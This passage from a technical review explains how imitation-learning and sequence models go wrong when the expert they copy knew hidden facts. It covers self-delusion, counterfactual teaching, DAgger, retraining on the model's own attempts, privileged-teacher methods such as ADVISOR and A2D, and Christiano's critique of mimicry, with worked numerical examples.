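Better experts therefore make the delusion worse. If the expert pulled the best arm 90% of the time and each other arm 2.5%, the threshold would fall to 2.7%. If the expert pulled the best arm 40% of the time and each other arm 15%, the threshold would rise to 27%, and the model would eventually escape from a wrong arm. Simulations by Swamy and colleagues also show an abrupt switch between success and failure, and the model succeeds over a wider range when the expert is noisier.

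The condition describes what happens on average once the belief has settled, not how often the model settles on a wrong arm. Above the threshold, a lucky early streak can still lead the model to the best arm, as happened in one of the printed runs.

The delusion vanishes if nothing relevant is hidden. A model that could see which box held the prize would gain no false information by opening one, and conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is negligible if the observations reveal the hidden fact clearly enough. For example, if a robot's camera shows which task it has to do, the robot's own movements add no information about the task. The observations also have to arrive in time. Opening a box reveals where the prize and the frog are, but a model that gets only one try can't use that information.

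### Words as evidence about their writer

In text, every word is an action, and the hidden variable is whatever the writer knew, intended or felt. Suppose a user types a word $x_1$, the model generates $x_2$, and the user adds $x_3$. To predict the fourth word, the model in effect infers the hidden variable $\theta$ from the first three:

$$P(\theta\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)\propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2).$$

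The factor $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$ would be right if a person had written $x_2$. Since the model generated it, the factor should be left out, as in the bandit. A trained language model doesn't compute the formula explicitly, but its training rewards predictions that agree with the formula when the factor is included.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the result with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it to tacos, the assistant agrees, and when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the menu is equally likely to have cheeseburgers or tacos. In the training text, staff know the menu and name the right dish 95% of the time, while customers are right 80% of the time. The model guesses "cheeseburgers" and the customer says "tacos". If the model's guess counts as a statement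 by staff, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of cheeseburgers, a probability of 83%. If it counts as an intervention, only the customer's correction matters, and the probability of cheeseburgers is 20%.

Douglas and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text. In the training data, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the paper, so the model's later sentences treat the guess as fact. Ortega and colleagues warn that the error could also spread between models. If a model's output ends up on the web and engineers train a new model on it, the training reinforces the old model's guesses.

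### Asking a model for a good result

Some methods, of which the Decision Transformer is the best known, train a sequence model on recordings labelled with their final reward. To get good behaviour, the user sets the label to a high reward and the model predicts the actions that go with it. Ortega and colleagues argue that this approach has the same problem, because choosing the label is also an action, and conditioning on it gives false information about the hidden facts.

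*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, each of which appears in a third of the recordings. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives 1 half of the time, but its losses bring its average reward down to −2.5. The third action never gives exactly 1. Among the recordings that ended with a reward of 1, two-thirds contain the safe action and one-third contain the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is $\tfrac23(1)+\tfrac13(-2.5)=-0.17$, however much data it has. Gambling looks safe because the selected recordings contain no losing gambles.

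They prove that such a request works reliably exactly when knowing the final result wouldn't change the forecast of what the environment does next. The gamble fails this test because a reward of 1 means that the gamble won. Their method avoids the problem by labelling each recording with the average reward of similar recordings instead of its own. On a version of this task, it earned the maximum reward of 1.0, while a Decision Transformer earned −0.02.

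Douglas and colleagues describe a related error in which the hidden fact is how the player will act later. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The recorded players choose at random. Most of those who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model asked to win therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although it would always follow a first diamond with two more. The model wins 2/3 of its games. The recorded players win 3/8 of theirs, and the best strategy always wins.

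*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures of such methods to a mismatch between the result the user asks for and the one that matters. Where the two agree, it argues, the method improves on the recorded behaviour but can be too cautious. Both examples fit this account. In the card game, the user asks for a win, which is the goal, and gets a cautious improvement. In the gambling example, the user asks for a reward of 1, but the goal is a high average reward.

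Asking a model for the outcome you want doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. Douglas and colleagues imagine a stock trader who always knows whether a price will rise or fall. Every recorded trade made a profit, so asking a model trained on those records for a profit doesn't change its predictions. It buys or sells at random and predicts a profit each time, but is right only half the time.

### Self-delusion and the copycat problem

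A model stuck on one arm looks much like an imitator that keeps braking at a green light. Both treat their own past actions as the expert's, an inference that would be correct if the expert had taken those actions. Swamy and colleagues call both kinds of repetition "latching" and point out that it is the same behaviour as Ortega and colleagues' self-delusion.

The copycat problem and self-delusion can have different causes, though. The copycat problem can occur even when the record contains everything the expert used, and in that case enough varied data and a good enough network would in principle fix it. Self-delusion occurs even if the model has learned the expert's behaviour perfectly, as with the bandit model, which has the exact probabilities and still settles on the wrong arm. An imitator whose camera can't show the light clearly has both problems, because part of what the driver knew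 is hidden from it.

Self-delusion also doesn't always lead to repetition. In the padlock game, it can lead the model to stop trying, because the model predicts that the lock is already open. In the stock example, the trades vary at random and only the predicted profits are wrong.

The two problems call for different remedies. Wen and colleagues reduced copying by hiding the previous action from the network. That would not work for the bandit model, which can't learn anything from a payout unless it knows which arm it pulled. Like the statistician, it has to treat its action as a cause of what followed but not as evidence about what came before.

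### Is this ordinary confounding?

Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote, without argument, that self-delusion is "unrelated" to observational confounding. But in the main text they call the hidden arrangement of the boxes a confounder and correct the prediction with the backdoor formula. Douglas and colleagues say that Zhang and colleagues had already described the same problem for imitation learning.

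The mathematics supports Douglas and colleagues. In the earlier pedestrian example, braking had a good outcome with probability 1 in the recordings and 0.5 when forced. Opening a box yields a prize with the same two probabilities, because in each case a fact that only the expert knew determined both the action and whether it would turn out well.

The footnote is more plausible if read as being about where the error enters. The robot that relied on a compass went wrong because of a misleading sensor, and it would have misread the needle even on its first step. Leaving out the compass solved the problem. A self-deluded model starts with correct predictions, and the error enters when it adds its own action to the history. Each further action adds more false evidence, so the error can grow during a single episode, though accurate feedback can remove it. Recording the hidden fact would prevent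 this. If the fact stays hidden, an action in the history is evidence of that fact only if the expert took it.

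## How can a model be trained not to learn from its own guesses?

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that learns from recordings of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down when they expect ice. The recordings leave out the forecast, so the car could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. That inference was right for the recorded drivers, who wouldn't have driven fast on an icy road.

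Recordings of an expert contain only actions chosen by someone who knew the hidden fact. A model that learns only from these recordings can't find out that actions chosen without knowing the fact reveal nothing about it. Most remedies therefore add such actions to the training data. The remedies differ in who chooses the actions and in how the model learns what the expert would have done.

### Scoring the model on what the expert would have done

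Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, which needs an expert who can answer questions during training. With their five slot machines, one training episode works like this:

1. The trainer picks the best arm at random and tells the expert but not the model.
2. The model gives each arm a probability, as its prediction of what the expert would pull next.
3. The model draws an arm from these probabilities and pulls it.
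4. The expert reveals which arm it would have pulled. The model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that arm, whichever arm it pulled itself.
5. The trainer discards the expert's answer. Only the model's pull and the resulting payout go into the history, and the next round starts from there.

If the expert's answers stayed in the history, they would reveal the best arm, and the model would learn to rely on hints it won't get later. The model also predicts each payout, and the trainer scores this prediction against the actual payout. Ortega and colleagues call this factual teaching.

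In the earlier case, the model pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. In recordings that begin this way, the expert pulls arm 3 again 27% of the time, and a clone learns to do so equally often. Under counterfactual teaching, these histories come from the model's own uninformed pulls. Arm 3 is the best arm in only one in 13 of them, and the expert names it 14% of the time.

The general argument is short. During counterfactual teaching, the hidden fact $\theta$ and a particular history occur together with probability

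$$P(\theta)\prod_{\tau}\pi(a_\tau\mid\text{earlier steps})\,P(o_\tau\mid\theta,\text{earlier steps},a_\tau),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's own policy. In recordings, the expert's policy, which depends on $\theta$, takes the place of $\pi$. The model can't see $\theta$, so $\pi$ is the same for every value of $\theta$ and cancels when we compare one value with another. This leaves the formula that treats past actions as interventions. The model's average penalty is lowest if it predicts the expert's policy averaged over the resulting beliefs:

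$$\pi(a\mid\text{history})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid do(\text{past actions}),\text{observations})\,\pi_E(a\mid\theta,\text{history}).$$

The model can learn this without a causal diagram, but the proof assumes that the network can represent the best answer and that training finds it. The trainer also has to keep the penalty at one step from changing how the model samples earlier actions, since training should treat those actions as fixed from outside.

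The procedure closely resembles DAgger, which also queries the expert about situations that the imitator reaches. Swamy and colleagues identify the procedure with Forward, a similar, older algorithm by Ross and Bagnell. Ortega and colleagues see a difference in purpose from DAgger. If nothing is hidden, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, but when something is hidden, the model needs the expert's answers however good its predictions are.

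Counterfactual teaching is harder to apply to conversation, because either side may produce any word. Ortega and colleagues treat the same word as two different symbols, depending on whether the user or the model produced it. A sequence of three words with two possible values each then has 64 possible histories instead of 8, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each.

### Why a recording can't take the expert's place

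With stored recordings, the trainer can use the first recorded action as the expert's answer, but later ones may not fit what the model has done. Suppose the recording shows the expert pulling arm 1, while the model draws arm 3. The trainer can score the model on the probability it gave to arm 1, but the recording doesn't show what arm 3 would have paid or what the expert would have done after that. The rest of the recording follows from arm 1, so it no longer fits the model's history.

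If the trainer switched to another recording that starts with arm 3, the model would learn that its own choices tend to be good, which is the delusion that the training should remove. The hidden fact may be different in the new recording. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of the recordings in which the expert pulls it first, compared with 20% of all episodes. It pays out 55% of the time in those recordings, while an arm pulled at random pays out 35% of the time.

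More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the 60% would stay the same even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from demonstrations alone an open problem and argued that any solution has to add assumptions about the hidden variable.

### A sharp boundary between success and failure

Swamy and colleagues simulated the five-armed bandit while varying how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong. They compared two learners that both see the whole history. The off-policy learner treats its own pulls as the expert's, and the on-policy learner treats them as interventions. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls for each combination of error rates.

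The on-policy learner matched the expert except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so contained no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert for some combinations of the two error rates and failed for others. When it failed, it chose its first arm at random and kept returning to it, so even after two thousand rounds of feedback it ended up on the right arm in only about one trial out of five. Swamy and colleagues warn that the behaviour is hard to predict, because a slight change in either error rate can turn success into failure.

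Both learners calculated their beliefs exactly from the true probabilities, so the simulation compares two formulas, not two ways of training a network. Vuorio and colleagues did train a network, using an endless supply of fresh recordings to teach a recurrent network, which has a memory, to imitate the bandit expert. Its behaviour closely matched the formula that counts the learner's own pulls as evidence, both on the expert's recordings and when the network acted for itself.

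Swamy and colleagues also prove a theorem about the long-run gap between the expert's and the imitator's average reward per step. For on-policy methods that query the expert, the gap is at most

$$H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ is the error that remains late in a long episode, measured on the imitator's own behaviour, and $H$ is an upper bound on the total harm from a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. On-policy methods that only compare the imitator's behaviour with the expert's, such as GAIL, have a similar bound without $H$. For off-policy methods, the bound is the sum of the errors at every step so far.

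The gap for on-policy methods shrinks to zero under these conditions:

- The history eventually reveals enough about the hidden context to judge which actions are good.
- The imitator is able to represent a policy whose error fades to zero as the history grows.
- The expert can recover from early mistakes at a limited cost, so $H$ doesn't grow with the length of the task.

The bandit meets all three. If an imitator wastes 20 pulls finding the right arm and loses at most 1 on each, it loses an average of at most 0.01 per step over 2,000 steps, and less over longer episodes. The theorem gives no estimate of how long the imitator will take to catch up, and no guarantee for a task with one attempt, such as choosing between the prize and the frog.

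Swamy and colleagues use a path along a cliff to show that a tighter proof could not remove the weakness in the off-policy result. The imitator steps off at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$ and gets no reward after falling. Its error fades to zero, but so does its chance of still being on the path, which is also $1/(t+1)$ after $t$ steps. Nothing is hidden from the imitator, so the failure comes from an irreversible mistake, not self-delusion. Methods that query the expert have no better guarantee here, because no expert can climb back up, so $H$ is as large as the rest of the episode.

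### Robots with a hidden target speed

Swamy and colleagues then trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The Half Cheetah expert knew the target, while the imitator was told only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The Ant imitator got no information about the target until step 200 and then saw it in full. Behavioral cloning learned from 25 recordings of the expert. DAgger started from the same recordings and then had the expert label the imitator's own runs in nine more rounds.

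On both robots, cloning's reward dropped sharply when the imitator could see the last five steps instead of only the current state, but DAgger's did not. Given enough time in the episode, DAgger with history also predicted the expert's actions on its own runs better than DAgger without history. When the Ant's target speed appeared at step 200, every method's error fell, and the on-policy methods' errors fell most.

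This fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. Both methods had the same amount of computing, but DAgger had far more data, because its nine rounds added 180 to 225 labelled runs to the original 25. Its data also covered the situations the imitator reached. Cloning with history could also have failed by copying the last action, which can happen without a hidden target.

### Retraining on the model's own attempts

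Even when the expert is unavailable, the model may still be able to act in the environment. Douglas and colleagues let a pretrained model act, then retrain it on records of what happened. In the game with the prize and the frog, the pretrained model opens a box at random and predicts a prize every time. Half of the records show a frog, so after retraining the model correctly gives the prize a probability of 1/2.

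The trainer has to sample the hidden fact anew for each attempt, and the environment has to respond to what the model actually did, but the model never needs to see the hidden fact. Retraining without the environment's response would only reinforce the model's guesses.

Douglas and colleagues tested this on their padlock, where the model knows the right settings of ten switches and has to guess the other five. They measured delusion as the distance between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance. The last row shows a model that learned only from random play, for as many training steps as the others had in total:

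| Model | Delusion measure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on experts | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
| Retrained on its own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the delusion but barely improved the model's play. Someone who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once tries 6 of the 32 possible settings, which opens the lock 19% of the time. To do much better, a player has to keep trying new combinations. The retrained model predicted that it might fail, but that alone didn't lead it to search for longer.

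The last row gives a reason to start with expert recordings even though they cause delusion. Douglas and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model the structure of a task, which takes a lot of data, and that a smaller amount of interaction can then remove the delusion.

### Forecasts that assume a worse player

Retraining also helps with the earlier card game, in which three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The model avoids opening with a diamond because it predicts the later moves from how the recorded players played, and they were worse than the player it is simulating. Douglas and colleagues call this error *predictor-policy incoherence*.

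Making the model play, keeping only the games it wins, and retraining on them corrects the forecast. The effect of each round follows from the rules of the game:

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

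Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, because opening with a diamond now always wins and opening with a heart wins half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game where the player sees the full state, the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, and the first policy gives every action some chance.

They tried it on noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, counting a draw as half a win. Asked to win, the model scored 0.71 when it moved first. After one round of retraining on 10,000 of its own games it scored 0.82, and after a second round 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, so play improved even though the measure did not fall steadily. The proof guarantees a fall only in the limit.

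Douglas and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberately leaving both errors in place, so that a powerful model stays wrong about what it can achieve. According to their results, this limit would weaken as soon as someone trained the model further on its own attempts.

### Finding the hidden fact by exploring

Retraining on outcomes corrects the model's predictions but doesn't show it what the expert would have done in a new situation. Vuorio and colleagues combine interaction with stored recordings of the expert, so they need neither a live expert nor a reward. Their method trains two networks:

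- An *inference model* guesses the hidden fact from a history. It trains on the imitator's own attempts by learning which hidden fact would best explain how the environment responded.
- A policy network learns to copy the expert's recorded actions, given the current state and the inference model's guess about the hidden fact in that recording.

The imitator chose its exploratory actions without knowing the hidden fact, so the inference model learns to infer that fact only from the actions' effects, not from which actions were chosen. Given a recording of the expert in the bandit, it would infer the best arm from the payouts, even though the expert's favourite arm would reveal it sooner. Once deployed, the agent alternates between updating its guess and acting as the expert would if that guess were true.

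On the bandit, the trained imitator closely matched the formula that treats its pulls as interventions. It needed the exploration data and more training than the ordinary clone.

Vuorio and colleagues then tested the new method on three simulated control tasks. In the first, the imitator had to land a spacecraft without knowing whether the controls for the left and right engines were swapped. In the other two, it controlled a robot, one with a hidden target speed and one with a hidden goal. Ordinary cloning did much worse than an imitator that could see the hidden fact. The new method clearly beat cloning on all three tasks and matched DAgger on two. It came close to DAgger on the third, where the robot may set off in the wrong direction and has to recover without an expert's help.

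These tests favour the method in some ways. The researchers generated unlimited expert recordings, and they made the environments partly random so that the expert's actions would be more informative than the outcomes. They acknowledge that the method doesn't fix gaps in what the expert's recordings cover.

GAIL did badly in the same tests, although the theorem of Swamy and colleagues covers methods of its kind. It beat cloning on the spacecraft but did worse than cloning on the two robots, even with four times as much data per training step as the other methods. The theorem applies only when the imitator has nearly solved its game against the network that tries to distinguish it from the expert, and in practice that game is often unstable. Vuorio and colleagues explain the failure on the bandit more specifically by GAIL's reward, which a policy can maximize by always making the same choice,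 even though the expert picks a worse arm 40% of the time.

### Logs from someone who didn't know the answer

The model's own policy cancelled in the argument for counterfactual teaching because it didn't depend on the hidden fact. Any other policy that doesn't depend on the hidden fact would cancel too, so the actions in the history don't have to come from the model. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) use this result to train their Decision-Pretrained Transformer in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Each training example contains a log of interactions with one task, a situation from the same task, and the best action in that situation. The log may come from random moves or an ordinary learning algorithm, but someone who knows the task supplies the best action.

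Lee and colleagues call a log *compliant* if each action depends only on what the log already shows. They prove that compliant logs lead to the same model whichever algorithm collected them, as long as the logs cover the same possibilities. They also prove that a model that perfectly fits such data behaves like Thompson sampling, which the Bayesian control rule also amounts to. For tasks with several steps, the proof needs slightly modified training. *Transformers as Decision Makers*, another 2023 paper, treats their design as a special case of a general framework. It notes that what a model learns generally depends on who collected the log, but that in this case it doesn't.

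On new five-armed bandits, the trained network explored about as well as standard algorithms designed for the purpose, although nobody had trained it to explore. In another test, it had to find an unknown goal in a room of 100 squares. Given a log of random moves that had earned an average reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5 on goals that weren't in the training data.

Lee and colleagues also trained a network on logs that partly came from an expert, which breaks the compliance condition. This network did better than the first when the test logs also came partly from an expert. An arm that appears often in such logs is probably a good one, so the actions are evidence. If the network had chosen those pulls itself, treating them as evidence in this way would be self-delusion.

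The main drawback is that someone has to know the best action in every training task to provide the labels. Lee and colleagues found that labels from policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning worked almost as well. Algorithm Distillation, an earlier method, doesn't need separate labels. It trains a model on stretches of a reinforcement learning algorithm's learning history to predict the algorithm's next action, and the algorithm started each task without knowing the answer. In the room with the hidden goal, it did worse than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer when the log contained random moves, since it learns to improve on the log but not necessarily to find the best action.

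### When the expert's recordings are enough

Vuorio and colleagues also give a partial answer to the problem of learning from demonstrations alone. They assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout each recording, that there are infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and that the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often. Each recording $i$ then shows completely how its environment responds, $\hat p_i$, and how its expert behaves, $\hat\pi_i$. An agent in a new episode can compare what it has seen with every recording:

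$$w_i\propto\prod_t \hat p_i(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad \pi(a\mid\text{history})=\sum_i w_i\,\hat\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

A recording gets a high weight $w_i$ if its environment would have responded to the agent's actions as the current one did. The weights don't include the probability of the actions themselves, so the agent treats its actions as interventions.

This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the assumptions supply the knowledge about the hidden variable that they said was missing. In the bandit, the expert pulls each of the four worse arms 10% of the time. A recording of 1,000 pulls therefore contains about 100 pulls of each worse arm and about 600 of the best one, enough to see which arm pays best without relying on the expert's preference. Learning this way is hardest when the expert never makes mistakes. The expert who knows where the prize is never opens the box with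 the frog, so even endless recordings don't show what happens when someone does.

Because real recordings are finite, Vuorio and colleagues also outline a practical version. It learns a model of the environment from the expert's recordings, uses that model to generate artificial episodes with actions that don't depend on the hidden fact, and trains the inference model on those episodes. It assumes that the way the environment responds determines what the expert does. The forecast of ice could meet that condition, since ice changes how the car responds to the brakes. But the hidden fact also has to stay the same for the whole drive, and a road can be icy on one stretch and dry on the next.

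## Can an imitator learn to look for information that the expert already had?

The remedies for self-delusion stop a model from treating its guesses as evidence, but they don't teach it to find out what it doesn't know. For example, an agent might face two closed boxes in random order, one worth +1 and the other −1. Lighting a lamp shows which box is which but reduces the reward by 0.1. The expert already knows, so it opens the good box, gets a reward of 1, and never lights the lamp.

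The best clone opens each box half the time, never lights the lamp, and earns 0 on average. An agent that lights the lamp and then opens the good box earns 0.9.

The clone can correctly give each box a 50% chance and still earn 0, so self-delusion isn't the cause. DAgger and counterfactual teaching don't help either. Whenever the trainer asks what the expert would do in the dark, the expert names a box. If the trainer lights the lamp for the student, the expert's answers teach the student to open the box that the lamp shows, but the student still never lights the lamp itself.

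The expert's actions alone can't teach the student whether to light the lamp. If lighting it reduced the reward by 2, it would be a mistake for the student, but the expert would behave in exactly the same way. The student therefore needs a reward or some other source of information. In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it earn more than any learner without that information could. They list conditions that an expert must meet before its advice alone can lead the learner to the best policy available to it. Language models that learn from writers who already knew the answer may ask too few questions for the same reason.

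### Teachers that cheat in simulation

Robotics engineers often deliberately create an expert that knows more than the imitator will. They first use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a *teacher* that receives *privileged information*, such as the exact position of every object and joint. They then train a *student*, which receives only what the real robot's sensors will provide, to copy the teacher. The student can learn by DAgger, since the teacher is a program that can be queried any number of times. This method lets the robot learn to act and to see separately, whereas a robot that learns from rewards and camera images has to learn both at once.

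Swamy and colleagues credit this recipe with successes in self-driving and walking robots. It can work because the imitator often discovers the hidden facts as it acts. For example, a walking robot can learn that the ground is slippery when its feet slip, without doing anything the teacher wouldn't have done.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied when copying a teacher works as well as learning from reward. In their model, each observation identifies the true state with probability at least $1-\delta$ and can be misleading otherwise. If the next state follows exactly from the current state and action, each observation adds to what the earlier ones revealed. With unlimited data, a student trained by a method similar to DAgger then falls short of the teacher by at most

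$$C\delta+2H\sqrt S\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states, $L$ the number of recent observations the student uses, and $C$ a constant. Total reward lies between 0 and 1. At $\delta=0.01$, each extra observation divides the second term by about 3.5.

If the state also changes at random, old observations go out of date. For example, a road might switch at random between ice and dry tarmac at every step, while the student's camera shows the wrong surface 10% of the time. The teacher drives slowly on ice and fast on tarmac, so the student does the wrong thing in a tenth of its steps, however many past pictures it uses. A student that learned from reward could find a moderate speed that works tolerably on both surfaces, although the teacher never drives at that speed.

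Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. Without random disturbances, DAgger students did best on all three and needed less computing time than reinforcement learning. Plain cloning kept up only on the walker. When they added random noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning did better than DAgger at higher noise levels. A longer history sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger. None of these tasks required a search, and the analysis excludes tasks that do.

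### Tasks that need a search or more caution

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, tested tasks where this kind of training fails. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the situation.) One task, Tiger Door, closely resembles the lamp example. Each move loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20, and hitting a hazard loses 100. The teacher knows where the goal and the hazard are, but the student has to press a button off the direct route to find out.

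The teacher earns 6, which is consistent with a seven-move route. A student that imitates it walks straight to one of the possible places. Half the time it earns 6, and half the time the hazard and the penalty for the same seven moves bring its total to −114, so it averages −54. Pressing the button first adds only two moves and earns a total of 2.

In the other tasks, the student should be cautious. In Frozen Lake, the teacher knows where the ice is weak and crosses safely, for an average reward of 10.66. The student can't see the weak ice and should walk around the lake, which earns 4, but imitation teaches it to cross, which earns −26.6. Warrington and colleagues also simulated a car passing a parked truck, with a child running out from behind it in half of the trials. The teacher slows down only if there is a child. The student can't see behind the truck and should slow down every time,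 but it learns to approach too fast and brakes too late.

### Combining imitation with reward

Reinforcement learning alone would solve the lamp puzzle, because an agent that tries all three actions soon finds that the lamp leads to reward. In longer tasks, the agent may never find the right sequence of actions. Starting with imitation and switching to reinforcement learning later doesn't always help. In the earlier puzzle with the coded door, the student first has to unlearn opening the other doors and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues point out that this is worse than starting without imitation.

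Their method, ADVISOR, decides between imitation and reward separately for each situation. It trains an extra policy purely by imitation, to find out how well the student could copy the teacher there. If $d$ is the distance between this policy's prediction and the teacher's action, ADVISOR gives imitation the weight

$$w=e^{-\alpha d}$$

and reward the weight $1-w$, where $\alpha$ is a setting that the engineer chooses.

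In the lamp example, the extra policy gives each box a probability of 1/2 in the dark, while the teacher gives one box a probability of 1. With Weihs and colleagues' distance measure (Kullback–Leibler divergence), $d=\ln 2$ and $w=2^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=4$, imitation has a weight of only 1/16, so the student learns its first move mostly from reward. Once the lamp is on, the student can copy the teacher exactly, so $d=0$ and it learns entirely by imitation.

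The table gives results for five of their tasks. The first three rows show average reward, and the last two show the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Fixed combinations of both | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded door (best possible: 1) | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Crossing a grid with rivers of lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Same, "Once Switch" version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
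| Walking to given coordinates in a simulated building | 79.0 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 88.2 |
| Finding a type of object in a simulated home | 31.6 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 29.9 |

Weihs and colleagues designed some of the small tasks to show the imitation gap, so the two navigation tasks are a fairer test. ADVISOR clearly performed best on the first. The second, finding objects, depends most on searching, and reinforcement learning ended slightly ahead on it. But after a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded in 22.7% of attempts and reinforcement learning in 11.1%.

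The formula can also make the student miss information it will need later. Suppose the lamp's switch is outside the room with the boxes. The teacher always walks straight in, whichever box is good, so the student can copy that step perfectly. ADVISOR then gives imitation a weight of 1, and the student walks past the switch.

Engineers can also give the privileged information to a *critic* instead of an expert. A critic is a network, used only during training, that estimates how much reward the student's actions will bring. In the lamp example, a critic that is given the arrangement scores opening box 1 as +1 in half of the episodes and −1 in the other half. Once the student has learned to follow the lamp, the critic always scores lighting it as 0.9, so lighting the lamp has the highest average score. This avoids the harm that the expert's knowledge caused, because the student learns from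 scores of its own actions instead of copying the expert's.

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared this approach with a student trained by DAgger to imitate a fully informed expert. The student learned faster at first but levelled off at lower performance. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the idea to robots that have to act in order to see. The critic uses the full state or extra sensors, while the policy uses only what the deployed robot will observe. The paper argues that the critic needs this extra information to train the policy correctly when the method favours actions with better-than-expected results.

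### Changing the teacher

Warrington and colleagues keep the imitation but adapt the teacher to its student. Their algorithm, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), repeats three steps:

1. Let the student act, at first sharing control with the teacher, and record the rewards.
2. Adjust the teacher by reinforcement learning, so that a student copying it would earn more.
3. Train the student to copy the adjusted teacher.

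In the lamp example, the teacher would learn to light a lamp it doesn't need, because students who copy this do better. Warrington and colleagues prove that an idealised version of A2D finds the best policy available to the student, provided that copying some teacher could produce it. In Tiger Door and Frozen Lake, A2D reliably found this policy. It needed about as many interactions as reinforcement learning with full information, while reinforcement learning from the student's images failed within that many interactions. In the driving task, A2D learned more slowly than plain imitation but got more reward and avoided hitting the child.

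*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs a teacher that engineers can retrain. ADVISOR works with a fixed teacher but has to train its extra policy before the weights are meaningful.

Song and colleagues found that a much simpler change to the teacher can help. If two states look alike to the student, a teacher that acts very differently in each is hard to copy. They therefore trained teachers with varying amounts of motor noise, which should make a teacher's behaviour less sensitive to small differences. Students then learned from these teachers in an environment with a noise level of 0.2, and the best students came from teachers trained with more noise than that. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the environment had no noise. Such a teacher still has no reason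 to look for information it already has, so the method helps when the student's information is blurred but not when the student has to search for it.

*Better than Your Teacher* (2024), on language-model agents, limits how much the teacher can use its extra information. The limited teacher acts as much like the informed one as it can while staying within a set distance of what an uninformed expert would do. If that distance is small, the limited teacher will usually search for the information, as the uninformed expert would. The method therefore needs an uninformed expert that already knows to search.

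### Copying someone more capable

An imitator may also lack the expert's abilities. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discusses this in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main appeal is that it would never do anything the user wouldn't do, which is a simple way to rule out most catastrophes.

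Christiano's counterexample is a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can stack the blocks only if it takes 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot fails with probability $p$, its behaviour matches a random human attempt with probability $0.05p$, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. This is highest at $p=1$, so the best mimic fails every time, even though we want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano notes that other natural measures of similarity give the same result.

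Christiano's answer is to return to maximising an objective, even if the aim is still to imitate people. The AI could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this approach sensible, but thinks direct imitation is still worth trying to fix because he wants to avoid some of the problems that maximisation can cause.

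Another answer is to record demonstrators who have the same limits as the imitator. If the person stacked the blocks by operating the robot's own arm, every recorded success would be slow enough for the robot to copy. If the person opening the boxes didn't know their contents, the recordings would show someone lighting the lamp. This method gives up some of the expert's skill, and it can't fix existing recordings.

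Christiano considers a person who has more information than the AI, but he counts this among the objections that aren't serious. He argues that the AI can predict the person's behaviour from its own sensors. The lamp example shows that this isn't enough, because the best prediction the AI can make from its sensors is that the person is equally likely to choose either box.

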